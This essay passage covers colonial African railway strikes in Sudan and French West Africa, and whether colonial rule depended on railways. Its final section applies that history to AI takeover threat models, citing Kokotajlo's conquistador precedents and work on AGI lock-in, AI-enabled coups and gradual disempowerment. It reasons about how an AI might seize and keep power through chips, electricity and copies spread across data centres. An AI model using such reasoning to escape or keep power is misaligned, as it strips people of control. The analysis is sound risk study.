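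Railway workers at Atbara formed the Workers' Affairs Association. In July 1947 they struck for about ten days to make the government recognise it, and the government gave way. They then asked for more pay. They held a short strike in January 1948 and another in March that lasted about a month. They went back with the promise of an inquiry into wages, and pay rises followed.

The workers had a strong bargaining position because Sudan earned most of its revenue from cotton, which had to reach Port Sudan by train. *Economic Development, Labour Policy, and Trade Unions in the Sudan, 1898-1958* (Curless, 2012) finds that the strikes delayed cotton exports and severely restricted the movement of other essential goods. The strikes also made officials fear a wider anti-colonial protest. The demands were about recognition and pay, but a government that could not export its cotton would soon have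 had trouble paying for anything else, including its police.

The government in Sudan legalised unions in 1948, under an ordinance that many workers disliked. Opponents of the ordinance held a one-day strike on 15 March 1949. When an MP asked in the House of Commons whether the law would break large unions into small local ones, the minister replied only that the British Trades Union Congress approved of it (UK Parliament, 1949). A year later, railway workers struck for a 75 per cent rise. About 50,000 other workers stopped work for three days in sympathy, and all transport services stopped, according to *Three-Day Strike in Sudan* (The Press, 1950). By the end of 1952 the country had 99 registered unions with an estimated 100,000 members.

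### Five months without a normal train service

The longest of these strikes, in French West Africa, lasted from 10 October 1947 to 19 March 1948 and involved about 17,000 railway workers and 2,000 wharf workers. Cooper follows it mainly through later interviews with strikers and the reports of police spies, who attended the union's meetings and kept predicting its collapse.

Earlier protests had been smaller and more divided. In 1938 auxiliaries struck at Thiès, the main railway junction in Senegal, against the wishes of the established union, which represented the permanent staff. Soldiers shot six strikers dead. The established union also stayed out of Senegal's general strike in 1946. That May younger members forced out its leader and replaced him with Ibrahima Sarr, a railway clerk, who promised to fight for auxiliaries and permanent staff together.

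Sarr's union wanted a single scale of pay and benefits for Africans and Europeans, and permanent posts for the auxiliaries. In April 1947 it called a three-day strike while the French president was visiting Senegal, and the government accepted both principles. But the railway had recently become a public corporation with its own accounts, and in August its board rejected the agreement, claiming that making about 2,000 auxiliaries permanent would more than triple the railway's deficit. The October strike was therefore about how to carry out principles that officials had already accepted, and who would decide.

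On 1 November, 487 Europeans and 38 Africans were trying to run the whole system. The railway began hiring replacements that month. By 2 January it had taken on 2,416 new workers, and 836 strikers had returned. At that pace it would have taken about a year to replace everyone, even if the recruits needed no training. In late January France sent about 300 of its own railwaymen, but many did not know the steam engines still in use in Africa. Some apparently asked to go home or pretended their equipment had broken down.

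The Ivory Coast workers went back on 5 January, partly through the influence of Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the colony's leading politician, whose party had grown out of an association of cocoa planters. The other three lines stayed out, though their managers gradually got more trains moving:

| Line | Staff at work, 1 February | Passenger traffic, mid-February | Goods traffic, mid-February |
|---|---|---|---|
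| Dakar–Niger | 32% | 12% | 43% |
| Conakry–Niger | 54% | 20% | 48% |
| Benin–Niger | 16% | 10% | 30% |

The staffing figures are percentages of the posts that the railway said it needed, and the traffic figures are percentages of the recent average. On two of the lines, goods traffic had recovered further than staffing, probably because managers gave freight priority over passengers. A railway running at a third of its normal traffic was a disaster for merchants and farmers, but the government could still have used it to move a few battalions. Sarr had told the strikers to stay at home and avoid demonstrations and sabotage, so they gave the government no reason to send troops.

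### How the strikers held out

The union started the strike at the end of the harvest, when food was plentiful, and after a railway workers' co-operative had filled its stores. The co-operative sold food to strikers on credit and ended up 1,560,000 francs in debt. Merchants lent trucks and gave money, and people in one Senegalese town offered ten tons of millet. Many strikers went back to their villages or received grain and fish from relatives. Women supported their households by trading in markets, and they taunted men who returned to work.

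Pierre Pelisson, the federation's chief labour inspector, concluded that African strikers could hold out longer than European ones because they had stronger ties outside their jobs and needed less. The strikers got food through their ties to the land, which officials had tended to assume would make workers hard to organise.

The government also chose not to use some of its strongest powers, such as placing the workers under military discipline or evicting those who lived in railway houses. A court sentenced Sarr to twenty days in prison for leading an illegal strike, but he never served the sentence. France had abolished forced labour in 1946 and was trying to show that its empire had changed, and Robert Delavignette, a senior official in Paris, warned that harsh measures would look like a retreat. The strikers might well have done worse against the government of 1938.

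### The settlement

A new High Commissioner, Paul Béchard, finally proposed terms that both sides accepted. They fell between the two positions on some points and followed the railway on the most expensive ones:

| Issue | Union's demand | Railway's position | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date from which auxiliaries' new status counts | 1 January 1947 | 1 October 1947 | 1 May for pay, 1 January for seniority |
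| Extra leave each year | 15 days | None | Up to 15 days, for family events only |
| Housing or an allowance | For everyone | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Cost-of-living allowance | The top rate for all grades | Put the old unequal rates into basic pay | As the railway wanted |

The workers also received a general pay rise of 20 per cent, officially because prices had gone up. Béchard agreed that nobody would be punished for striking, but the strikers lost their pay for the days they missed. The railway could still reduce its staff, and it dismissed 1,133 workers in August 1948 and another 380 in September, after long negotiations in which the union saved many jobs.

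By 1950 permanent staff made up over 31 per cent of the workforce, up from about 12 per cent before the strike, but most workers still had no permanent post. A financial review in 1952 estimated that auxiliaries' pay had risen by 77 per cent since 1948, though part of this only kept up with prices. Even so, the review listed the workers' gains among the main causes of high freight charges.

### Better terms and the end of colonial rule

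Mansour Niang, one of the strikers, said in 1994 that the strike had been about respect for their work and that the "spirit of independence" was not behind it. Ousmane Sembène's novel *God's Bits of Wood* (1960) instead tells it as a popular struggle against colonialism, with a women's march from Thiès to Dakar at its climax. Cooper found no trace of the march in the police reports, and several witnesses said that it had not happened. Some strikers resented Sembène for taking over their story.

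The union's demand for equality with French railwaymen fits his account, because it made sense only if Africans and Frenchmen belonged to the same political system. Sarr attacked colonialists in his speeches, but he also appealed to a "new and true France" and reminded his audiences that Africans had fought for French freedom. Cooper explains in *Citizenship between Empire and Nation* that most of the federation's politicians wanted to end colonial rule without necessarily founding separate nation-states. They also did little for the strikers. Léopold Senghor, later Senegal's first president, supported them in private but avoided taking their side in public. He recruited Sarr as a candidate after the strike.

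Strikers can weaken a government without trying to remove it. Thousands of railway workers had defied the administration for months and returned to work on better terms. Officials also had to consider what equality would cost if every worker in the empire demanded it. Cooper thinks this helped change French minds in the mid-1950s, when ministers began to hand more responsibility to African governments. His argument about the cost of staying is persuasive, though it is hard to separate the effect of the railway strike from that of the many other claims for equal pay and benefits.

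Other causes probably contributed more to independence than the railway strike did. France had lost a war in Indochina and was fighting another in Algeria, African parties were winning elections, and colonial powers had little support at the United Nations. Niger and Mauritania, in the same federation as Senegal, became independent in 1960 as Senegal did, though neither had a working railway. The strike may have affected them indirectly, since Paris made policy for the whole federation, but railway workers could not have forced the French out of either colony.

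The quarrel between Britain and Egypt did more to bring about Sudan's independence than the strikes did. Each wanted to stop the other from controlling Sudan, which gave Sudanese politicians room to bargain. After army officers took power in Egypt in 1952, their government accepted Sudan's right to decide its own future, and Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956. The Atbara workers had made British rule more expensive and had shown other workers how to organise. A large railway strike began in East Africa in 1959, but Britain was already preparing Tanganyika for self-government.

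Independence did not end the conflict between railway workers and governments. *City of Steel and Fire*, Sikainga's history of Atbara, covers the workers' struggles with Sudan's rulers until 1984. Sarr became an ally of Senegal's first prime minister, Mamadou Dia. When Dia and Senghor fell out in 1962, Senghor's government imprisoned Dia and Sarr.

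## Did control depend on railways? Comparisons and statistical studies

Railway workers could hurt a government that depended on trains, but some colonial governments established themselves before they had any, as in the French Soudan, Northern Nigeria and the south of German East Africa. Ethiopia is a different kind of test, because its ruler defeated a European army and kept a say over the railway that foreigners later built to his capital.

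| Territory | End of the main fighting | Arrival of the railway |
|---|---|---|
| French Soudan | 1898, capture of Samori | Bamako, 1904 |
| Northern Nigeria | 1903, capture of Kano and Sokoto | Kano, 1911 |
| Southern German East Africa | 1907, end of the Maji Maji War | No main line under German rule |
| Ethiopia | 1896, defeat of Italy at Adwa | Addis Ababa, 1917 |

An army could evidently conquer without a finished railway. It is harder to tell whether a government could keep control for many years without one, because trains reached Bamako and Kano within a decade of the conquest.

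### The French advance to the Niger

In 1879 and 1880 Louis Brière de l'Isle, the governor of Senegal, and Jean Jauréguiberry, the navy minister, promoted a railway from the Senegal River to the Niger to carry French troops and trade into the grasslands south of the Sahara. Work began in 1881 at Kayes, which river steamers could reach only in the rainy season. When parliament refused more money at the end of 1883, the builders had laid little more than 30 miles of track. The line reached Bafoulabé, about 80 miles from Kayes, around 1888, and Bamako in 1904. Trains could not run all the way from Dakar to Bamako until 1923.

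The French army advanced without the railway. Gustave Borgnis-Desbordes founded a fort at Bamako in February 1883, 21 years before the first train arrived. Louis Archinard took Segu, a capital of the Tukulor empire, in April 1890. In September 1898 a French column captured Samori Touré, who had been fighting the French on and off since 1882.

Steamers brought supplies to Kayes, and a chain of forts with a telegraph line protected the road beyond. Most of the soldiers were African. Bambara fighters, whose kingdom the Tukulor had conquered a generation earlier, joined the attack on Segu. Archinard made one of their princes ruler there, then had him executed within two months. Hunger was a major cause of Samori's defeat. His army had stripped and burned the country to deny food to the French, and his followers were starving when the column found them.

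The unfinished railway helped a little. From about 1888 it covered roughly a quarter of the distance from Kayes to Bamako, and animals or porters carried everything the rest of the way. If parliament had cancelled the line, the campaigns would have cost more but would probably have ended the same way.

A later war fits the railway argument better. In November 1915 people between the Volta and Bani rivers rose against French rule and army recruitment. Much of the region was over 200 miles from the railway, and the French needed several thousand soldiers and most of a year to defeat them. A revolt in Bélédougou, close to Bamako and the railway, ended much sooner, but it was also far smaller, so distance from the railway was only one of the differences.

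### Emirs and tax collectors in Northern Nigeria

The Royal Niger Company, a British trading firm with a royal charter, took Bida and Ilorin in early 1897 with steamers, machine guns and about 500 African soldiers. The British government took over from the company in 1900. In February 1903 about 700 African soldiers under British officers captured Kano, and in March they took Sokoto. Caliph Attahiru fled east with thousands of followers, and British troops killed him at Burmi in July.

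The railway came later. Girouard, who succeeded Lugard as head of the colony in 1907, began a line from Baro, on the Niger, that reached Kano in 1911. Until then the troops had moved by river and on foot, except on a short tramway near Zungeru.

Such a small force could hold the country because Lugard kept the existing government. The emirs, who ruled the provinces of the caliphate, already had courts, district heads and tax collectors. Lugard replaced those who resisted with members of the ruling families who would cooperate. His tax laws of 1904 and 1906 left much of the collection to the emirs' officials, who kept part of the money. People were therefore paying tax under British supervision for years before the first train arrived. When the Satiru revolt broke out in 1906, the ruling families sided with the British.

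This is strong evidence that a colonial government could collect tax and enforce orders without a railway. But Northern Nigeria's stability depended partly on an annual grant from the British Treasury. A railway could reduce the cost of ruling the colony even if it had not made that rule possible.

*Colonial Rule and Religious Change* (2026) cites evidence from colonial administrative records that French colonisation ended roughly twice as many African polities as British colonisation did. But the French still needed intermediaries. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) describes how they appointed canton and village chiefs, often for their loyalty or French education rather than their right to succeed. These chiefs collected taxes, recruited labour and enforced the *indigénat*, a code that let officials punish Africans without an ordinary trial.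 Both empires therefore depended on African officials in places that no train reached, although the British more often used men whose families had ruled before.

### Hunger in southern German East Africa

When the Maji Maji War began in July 1905, the Germans had only just started building their Central Railway from Dar es Salaam. It reached Morogoro, about 130 miles inland, in December 1907, after the war. It reached Tabora in 1912 and Kigoma, on Lake Tanganyika, in February 1914. It never came near the Matumbi Hills or Songea, where much of the fighting had taken place.

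Ships carried African soldiers, marines and supplies to Kilwa and Lindi, where trains might otherwise have been used, and columns marched inland from there. Some African rulers fought on the German side, as did Hehe auxiliaries, although Hehe warriors had destroyed a German expedition in 1891.

Machine guns broke up large attacks, and the rebels then turned to smaller raids. Officers responded by burning villages and fields and seizing grain. Captain Wangenheim argued in 1905 that fighting alone would achieve little and that only hunger could force a final submission. The German government later estimated that 75,000 Africans had died, mostly from famine and disease, and some historians put the number at 250,000 or more.

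The south saw no comparable revolt before the First World War. A region without a railway therefore stayed under German control for seven years, a fairly short time, before British and Belgian armies invaded the colony. The peace is also easy to explain without transport. The earlier war had killed or scattered a large part of the population, and the new governor, Albrecht von Rechenberg, moved away from the forced cotton growing that had helped to cause the revolt. The Germans had shown that an army could do without a railway if it was willing to starve the country, but starving it destroyed the labour and tax revenue they wanted.

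### Adwa and the line from Djibouti

On 1 March 1896 Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia destroyed an Italian army at Adwa. His army of roughly 100,000 had tens of thousands of modern rifles, some of which Italy had supplied when it hoped to make him a dependent ally. The Italians had about 17,700 men, including Eritrean soldiers, and around 6,000 of them were killed. Neither side's rifles were much better than the other's, so numbers and tactics decided the battle.

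Both armies were running out of food. Menelik's soldiers had eaten much of what they could find around Adwa, and he would soon have had to move. General Oreste Baratieri's supplies came from Massawa, but the Italian railway there ran only about 17 miles inland, and Adwa was over 100 miles away. He wanted to withdraw, but Francesco Crispi, the prime minister, had telegraphed him a few days earlier to mock his slow progress, and Baratieri's brigade commanders also urged an attack. A longer railway might have allowed him to wait until Menelik's army broke up. The telegraph probably harmed him, because it let an impatient government in Rome press him.

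Menelik had granted a railway concession to his Swiss adviser, Alfred Ilg, in 1894, two years before the battle. Construction did not begin until 1897, at the French port of Djibouti. The line reached Dire Dawa in 1902 and then stopped for years, partly for lack of money and partly because Menelik objected when the company gave the French government more control over it. He had reason to fear that a foreign army would use the line. Trains reached Addis Ababa in 1917, four years after his death.

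Meanwhile, Ethiopia had conquered a large territory to its south without any railway. Pierskalla, De Juan and Montgomery (2019), in *The Territorial Expansion of the Colonial State*, mention that it controlled restive districts there through a system of armed settlers. These soldiers lived among the conquered people, who had to give them food and labour. A garrison fed this way needs few supplies from its base, though it places a heavy burden on the people. Ethiopia kept most of the south until Italy invaded again in 1935. This is better evidence than Adwa that durable control was possible without railways.

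### Headrick, Cooper and Herbst

Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* is the usual starting point for arguments about technology and conquest. He argues that Europeans had long had motives for taking African land but no cheap way to do it. Steamers took them up the rivers, quinine kept more of them alive in malarial country, and breech-loading rifles and machine guns enabled small forces to beat large ones. Once conquest became cheap, weaker motives were enough to cause it.

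The four cases support much of this, especially what he writes about river steamers and rifles. Headrick divides European expansion into exploration, conquest and the building of transport networks that tied colonies to the European economy. Most African railways belong to the last stage rather than to conquest, although the Sudan Military Railway is an exception. The railway reached Kano eight years after the soldiers did, which fits Headrick's account but counts against the view that the railway created British control there. Ethiopia is harder for his account to explain, because an African ruler there bought the same weapons and used them effectively. Headrick gives more attention to such European failures in *Power over Peoples* (2010).

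By contrast, Cooper, who wrote about the West African railway strike, argues in his 1994 article *Conflict and Connection* that colonial power was "more arterial than capillary". The philosopher Michel Foucault had described modern power as capillary because it reached into everyday life everywhere. Colonial governments could concentrate soldiers, money and officials in a few places and burn a village that defied them, but elsewhere they had little means of supervising people day by day and left most of that work to chiefs.

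Cooper's metaphor of arteries suits railways, but it also covers cities, mines, plantations and ports. A strong emir could collect tax far from any of these, but Cooper's argument does explain why government was so uneven. It also fits the strikes, since workers on the main lines could resist in ways that a scattered rural population could not. And it is consistent with the fact that officials could conquer a district and still know very little about what happened in it.

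The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst explains the same unevenness by cost. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), he argues that governments on the continent faced large, thinly populated territories that cost more to control than they could bring in. In Europe, a state that failed to hold its borderlands might lose them to a neighbour. The colonial powers in Africa had agreed on their borders, so they had less need to govern every district closely, and they did the minimum and spent as little as they could.

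Rough arithmetic shows how much a post's tax revenue depends on population density. Suppose officials can collect tax within 30 miles of their post, an area of about 2,830 square miles. At three people to the square mile, as in north-eastern Northern Rhodesia, they can reach about 8,500 people. If one person in four pays three shillings, the post raises about £320 a year, hardly enough to employ one European. At 100 people to the square mile, it would raise over £10,000. The tax rate and the share of taxpayers are only illustrative, but the ratio between the two totals comes from density alone. A railway would reduce the cost of supplying the thinly populated post but would not give it more taxpayers.

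If Herbst is right, government should have spread outwards from the coast and the capital and reached the poorest and most distant places last. The evidence from German East Africa does not fit that prediction well.

### Where the Germans put their stations

Pierskalla and colleagues used German yearbooks, maps and an officer's history of the Schutztruppe to follow the spread of government stations from 1890 to 1909. Station staff collected taxes, organised forced labour, judged disputes and protected trade. The colony's whole German administrative and military staff numbered only 403 in 1905, or about one person for every 950 square miles. (The article gives the colony's area as about 200,000 square kilometres, but its own grid covers more than a million.)

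They divided the colony into 450 squares, each 50 km across, and asked what made a square likely to have a station. One measure was earlier fighting. They were able to locate 166 of the 235 battles in the officer's history, and combined the number of battles in each square with its distance from the nearest one. The other measure, the "territorial control value", was the amount by which a new station in a square would reduce the distance from all squares to their nearest station. In symbols, the value of square i is

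V(i) = Σ max(0, d(k) − d(k,i))

where d(k) is the distance from square k to its nearest existing station, d(k,i) is its distance from square i, and the sum covers all the squares.

In a row of five squares with centres 50 km apart and a station in the left-hand square, the distances to the station are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 km, a total of 500 km. A new station in the second square would reduce the total by 200 km, and one in the fourth would reduce it by 350 km. A government that wanted its troops within reach of everyone would choose the fourth, although the second would be easier to supply.

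The main model was

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = year + γ × battles + θ × control value + other conditions

where p is the probability that a square has a station. The other conditions included population, roads, rainfall, tsetse flies, distance from the coast and suitability for cotton and rubber. Moving from the lowest to the highest value of the battle measure raised the probability from 3.8 to 13.4 per cent. For the control value, the same change raised it from about 2 to 88 per cent. Suitability for cotton and rubber made no consistent difference, and distance from the coast had no clear effect.

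These results suggest that officials put stations where people had fought them, and in gaps on the map, even where the land was remote and promised little revenue. Records give a reason for 35 of the 81 stations, and the main reason was to pacify a particular area or people. Herbst may still be right that each station could do little. Officials generally collected taxes only within two days' march of a station. At 15 miles a day, 81 stations could have taxed only about 60 per cent of the colony, even if their areas did not overlap.

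The size of the effects is less certain. Once a square received a station, Pierskalla and colleagues fixed its control value at the level from before the station opened, while the values of empty squares kept falling as the network grew around them. Squares with stations would therefore tend to have higher values than empty ones even if officials had chosen them at random. Comparing only the squares that were still empty each year would avoid this problem. The article also reports that an increase of one standard deviation adds 6.9 percentage points for battles and 4.5 for control value. This reverses their order in the larger comparison and is hard to reconcile with the model's coefficients.

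Fighting and stations could also influence each other, since people might attack because they expected a station. The researchers therefore predicted where fighting would occur from fortified villages, the number of armed men and earlier wars between neighbours, and the effect remained. But a fortified village might attract a station before any fighting, in which case this method would not isolate the effect of battles. When the researchers compared each square only with itself over time, the effect of battles was no longer statistically clear.

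Squares whose people had a centralised government before colonial rule were less likely to have a station. Earlier fighting also had a weaker effect there when the researchers measured it with a five-year delay. They suggest that leaders with a working hierarchy could turn resistance into a negotiated agreement with the Germans. Northern Nigeria is a much larger example of this kind of agreement with a colonial power.

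The study does not measure railways, so it cannot show whether trains strengthened the stations. But by the last year it covers, the Central Railway had not got far beyond Morogoro, and no train had ever reached most of the stations. The Germans had extended their government across the colony with foot soldiers and porters, though their control within the network of stations was often weak.

### Why governments built lines, and what changed beside them

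Jedwab and Moradi's *Colonial Investments and Long-Term Development in Africa* records the builders' main reasons for each railway in sub-Saharan Africa. Military domination appeared in 35.5 per cent of cases, mining in 36.0 per cent and cash crops in 42.4 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some lines had several purposes. Jedwab and colleagues define military domination to include both moving troops against Africans and showing rival Europeans that a colony was under effective control, so only some of the military cases concerned revolts. However, officials may have adjusted their reasons to suit whoever was paying.

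Railways took 31.4 per cent of public spending in the Gold Coast between 1898 and 1931, and 30 per cent in French West Africa between 1910 and 1956.

Jedwab and Moradi's main evidence comes from the Gold Coast. As in the Kenyan study, they compared areas near the track with areas further away. They studied the colony's two main lines and divided the land into 2,091 squares about 11 km across. The western line served gold mines at Tarkwa and Obuasi, then continued to Kumasi, the Asante capital, so that the British could send troops there quickly. The eastern line ran from Accra to Kumasi.

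Before the railways, cocoa could not be carried far at a profit. Jedwab and Moradi estimate that a ton cost £20.9 to grow and sold on the coast for £31.3, leaving £10.4, or 208 shillings, for transport and profit. Porters charged five shillings a ton-mile, which would use up the margin in about 42 miles. Trains charged around half a shilling, so the same money would take the cocoa more than 400 miles. The calculation applies 1920s prices to transport in 1900, but the difference between porters' and trains' charges is too large for that to matter much. They estimate that by 1927 the railways were responsible for 44.5 per cent of cocoa production.

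Governors had also proposed other routes, and chance helped decide which routes were built. The end of a war stopped a proposed line from Cape Coast in 1874. Another governor retired before he could build his central route, and a third died on his way to a conference about two more routes. Jedwab and Moradi found no similar growth along these unbuilt lines.

Jedwab and Moradi (2016), in *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Poor Countries*, extended the comparison to most of the rest of Africa and found that economic activity was still concentrated along the old lines long after the railways had decayed. Together with the Kenyan study, this finding is good evidence that railways moved people and trade. But a government could collect more customs duties and freight charges from the resulting growth without controlling villages any more closely.

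Kumasi is the place in the study where control mattered most. British troops occupied it in 1896 without a railway. The Asante rose in 1900 and besieged the governor in his fort, and a relief column had to march from the coast. The railway arrived in September 1903, and the Asante never fought another war on that scale. But by then the British had defeated them and deported their leaders, and many farmers soon had cocoa to sell. The railway could have discouraged another revolt, but so could these other changes.

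### Roads for governments and for rebels

Better transport can also help people who oppose the government. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021) studied this in modern Africa in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*. They used machine learning to digitize old Michelin road maps, then calculated travel times. For each ethnic group, they measured how easily the government could reach the group's territory from the capital and how easily the group's members could reach one another. They call the difference "relational state capacity", so a road that improves both kinds of travel equally does not change it.

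A 10 per cent fall in the government's access, or a 10 per cent rise in a group's internal connections, was associated with 1.8 per cent more armed groups, 1.4 per cent more battles between them and 1.3 per cent more battles with government forces. These effects are modest. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling a group's internal connections would mean about 14 per cent more armed groups.

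Governments may build roads because they expect a revolt, or avoid building them where one is under way. To reduce the resulting bias, Müller-Crepon and colleagues simulated the networks that would best connect each country's population and used them to predict travel times on the real roads. The results supported their main estimates. The method assumes that, after allowing for where people live and similar conditions, the simulated network affects conflict only through the real one. This is a strong assumption because population patterns can influence politics in many ways.

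The conflicts in the study began in 1997 or later, so its percentages don't necessarily apply to the 1890s. Railways also differ from roads because one operator runs the trains. Rebels could march along a track but could not easily use it to carry an army, so a colonial railway probably helped the government more than a public road would have. But workers and activists also travelled by train, and the strikes in Sudan and French West Africa spread along the lines.

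The same idea helps explain German East Africa's difficulties in 1905. The Maji Maji fighters had messengers and paths connecting their communities, while the government had few stations and no railway nearby. Its advantage was that it could reach the edge of the region by sea.

### Lines laid where governments wanted control

Governments chose where to put railways, and their choices depended on the things that a researcher would want to explain. They sent some lines towards places that they expected to resist and others towards places that were already safe and profitable. A simple comparison of districts with and without trains therefore mixes two quantities:

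observed difference = effect of the railway + difference that would have existed anyway

Comparing districts with and without railways can mislead when governments built lines towards people they feared, as with the line to Kumasi. Suppose a railway halves the number of revolts in a district that would otherwise have had eight in ten years. That district has four revolts, while a quieter district without a railway has three. The comparison makes the railway look harmful, although it prevented four revolts.

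It is also easy to credit railways with peace that came before them. Girouard built to Kano after the emirs had begun to cooperate, and the Sudan government built into the Gezira after the Khalifa was dead. Both districts were mostly peaceful once they had trains, but much of that peace predated the lines. Political conditions continued to influence transport investment after colonial rule. Jedwab and Storeygard (2019), in *Economic and Political Factors in Infrastructure Investment*, found that African transport investment between 1960 and 2015 was strongly correlated with political conditions, including ethnic divisions and the degree of centralisation before colonial rule.

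The Kenyan and Gold Coast studies dealt with this problem by looking at places between the terminals and along unbuilt routes. This works well for population and cocoa, but officials chose the terminals deliberately, and these were often the places that governments most wanted to control, such as Kumasi and Khartoum.

Troops could also leave the train and march. If a reserve rode most of the way and then put down a revolt 60 miles from the track, the railway would have helped to control a district that the study counts as having no railway. Comparing near and distant districts would then understate the railway's effect, and might show no difference if the railway made the whole colony easier to control.

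Another approach is to follow the same place as its transport improves. In *State reach and development in Africa since the 1960s*, Müller-Crepon (2021) calculated road travel times to capitals from 1966 to 2016 for squares 5 km across, and found that development outcomes improved where those times fell. Comparing each place with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences such as terrain. This would be harder for the colonial period, because police, settlers and new taxes often arrived together with a new railhead.

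Large revolts were also rare, so even a good comparison would have few to count. Tax receipts, garrison sizes and the time troops took to arrive would provide more data. Pierskalla and colleagues assembled yearly tax revenue by station for German East Africa and found that it fell after violence and recovered later. A similar study could compare receipts before and after the Central Railway arrived. But the railway reached Tabora in 1912 and the German annual reports end in 1914, so there are only about two years of figures after its arrival there.

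## What the colonial case suggests about an AI holding power

An army could enter a district years before a government could rule it. This difference between seizing power and keeping it also matters in arguments about whether an AI system could take power from people. Because no AI system has done so, writers on the subject look for cases in which a small group defeated a much larger population. Conquests are better evidence about seizing power than about keeping it, since an army can win with supplies for only a few weeks.

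### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, made an argument of this kind in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts in 2020. He was answering the view that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo thinks all three had somewhat better technology than their enemies and were more skilled in strategy and diplomacy, probably because other Spaniards and Portuguese had done similar things before. He concludes that an AI only moderately better than its rivals might take over in favourable circumstances, perhaps without any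 new physical technology.

Local allies did most of the fighting for the conquistadors. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Pizarro ruled through a captive emperor and then through puppets. Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers might similarly defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using obedient humans to put down revolts by the rest. The conquest of Africa supports this part of his argument, because most soldiers in the European armies there were African.

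Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on the post that disease explained the American conquests better than technology or cunning. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer Africa until the late nineteenth century, because Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if the Aztecs and Incas had lost 90 per cent of their strength to it, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. Barnett thought that a state that lost 90 per cent of its people would also lose its chain of command, and so nearly all its power. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk that June, he said that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

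African history doesn't settle this dispute. Small European-led forces took most of the interior within about twenty years without epidemics on the scale of those in the Americas, which counts against Barnett. But their advantage in weapons was much greater than Cortés's, so their success is poor evidence that a small advantage is enough for conquest.

Kokotajlo discusses supply only briefly in the AI Impacts post. He writes that the conquests were "more or less completed without support from home", and that Cortés could not get fresh supplies while the Aztecs could draw on their own population. But Cortés had 80,000 local allies who could provide food and recruits, so he had a line of communications of a kind, though it did not run back to Spain. Establishing full control took much longer than seizing the country. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance of Inca territory to 1572, forty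 years after Pizarro arrived.

### Arguments about keeping power

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss how power could be kept. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do nearly all the mental work that people do. Human governments change partly because leaders die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AGI could store an exact record of its goals, keep copies in many places and check its working systems against them. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. This would be technically possible if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. With that much support, it would have few supply problems.

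The colonial record supports the point about successors. Soldiers shot six railway strikers dead at Thiès in 1938, but nine years later officials would not even evict strikers from railway houses. France still had soldiers in West Africa, but politics in Paris had changed. An AI institution with fixed goals would not become more lenient in this way.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people using AI to seize a state. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to take part. If AI systems did their work, a few leaders could stage a coup without them. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI workers that obey only the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most capable models. The mutinies in Uganda in 1897 and Khartoum in 1924 show why a ruler might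 want soldiers who could not mutiny.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing power without anyone seizing it. In its scenario, companies and governments replace human workers because AI is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. The paper argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It compares a state that lived on the profits of AI to one that lives on oil, which can give less attention to its people.

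The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That progress would need a steady supply of electricity and equipment.

None of these works is mainly about supply or communication. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how to store and copy information, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concentrate on obedience. Kulveit and colleagues discuss supply chains, but mainly the ones people need to live. The comparisons below between an AI's needs and a colonial government's are therefore inferences from the railway and telegraph evidence, and these writers may not agree with them.

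### Electricity, chips and factories

An AI system runs on specialised chips in data centres, which need a constant supply of electricity, much as an army needs food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 3.8 kilowatt-hours per litre of fuel, so running the centre without the grid would take about 630,000 litres a day, or some twenty road tankers. Operators usually store enough fuel for a few days at most.

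Chips are more like locomotives. They last for years, but they eventually fail and the replacements come from distant factories. If a fraction f of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t

These failure rates are only illustrative:

| Chips failing each year | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
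| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

An AI might be able to seize power with the chips that already existed, just as Kitchener, who had supplies for 21 days, fought at Omdurman on the seventh. To keep power, it would need new chips as the old ones wore out, and people or machines to make them. Better software might get more work out of the remaining chips, but that would only delay the problem, since cooling equipment and transformers wear out too.

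Few places can make the most advanced chips. A Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Anyone who wanted to keep large data centres running for decades would have to control industries in several countries or stay on good terms with them.

An AI would have one advantage over a garrison stuck at the end of its railway. If one data centre lost its electricity, the software could run in another that already had a copy and enough spare chips. Grids also usually have more than one route between a power station and its customers, and the South African War showed how much a second route helps when the first breaks.

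### Messages between copies

The telegraph carried orders much faster than soldiers could travel. An AI system can be copied over the same network that carries the order, so a central reserve made of software could cross the world in minutes or hours, limited mainly by the number of free chips at the other end. Physical work would still take as long as before. If an electrical transformer burned out, for example, someone would have to drive a new one to the site.

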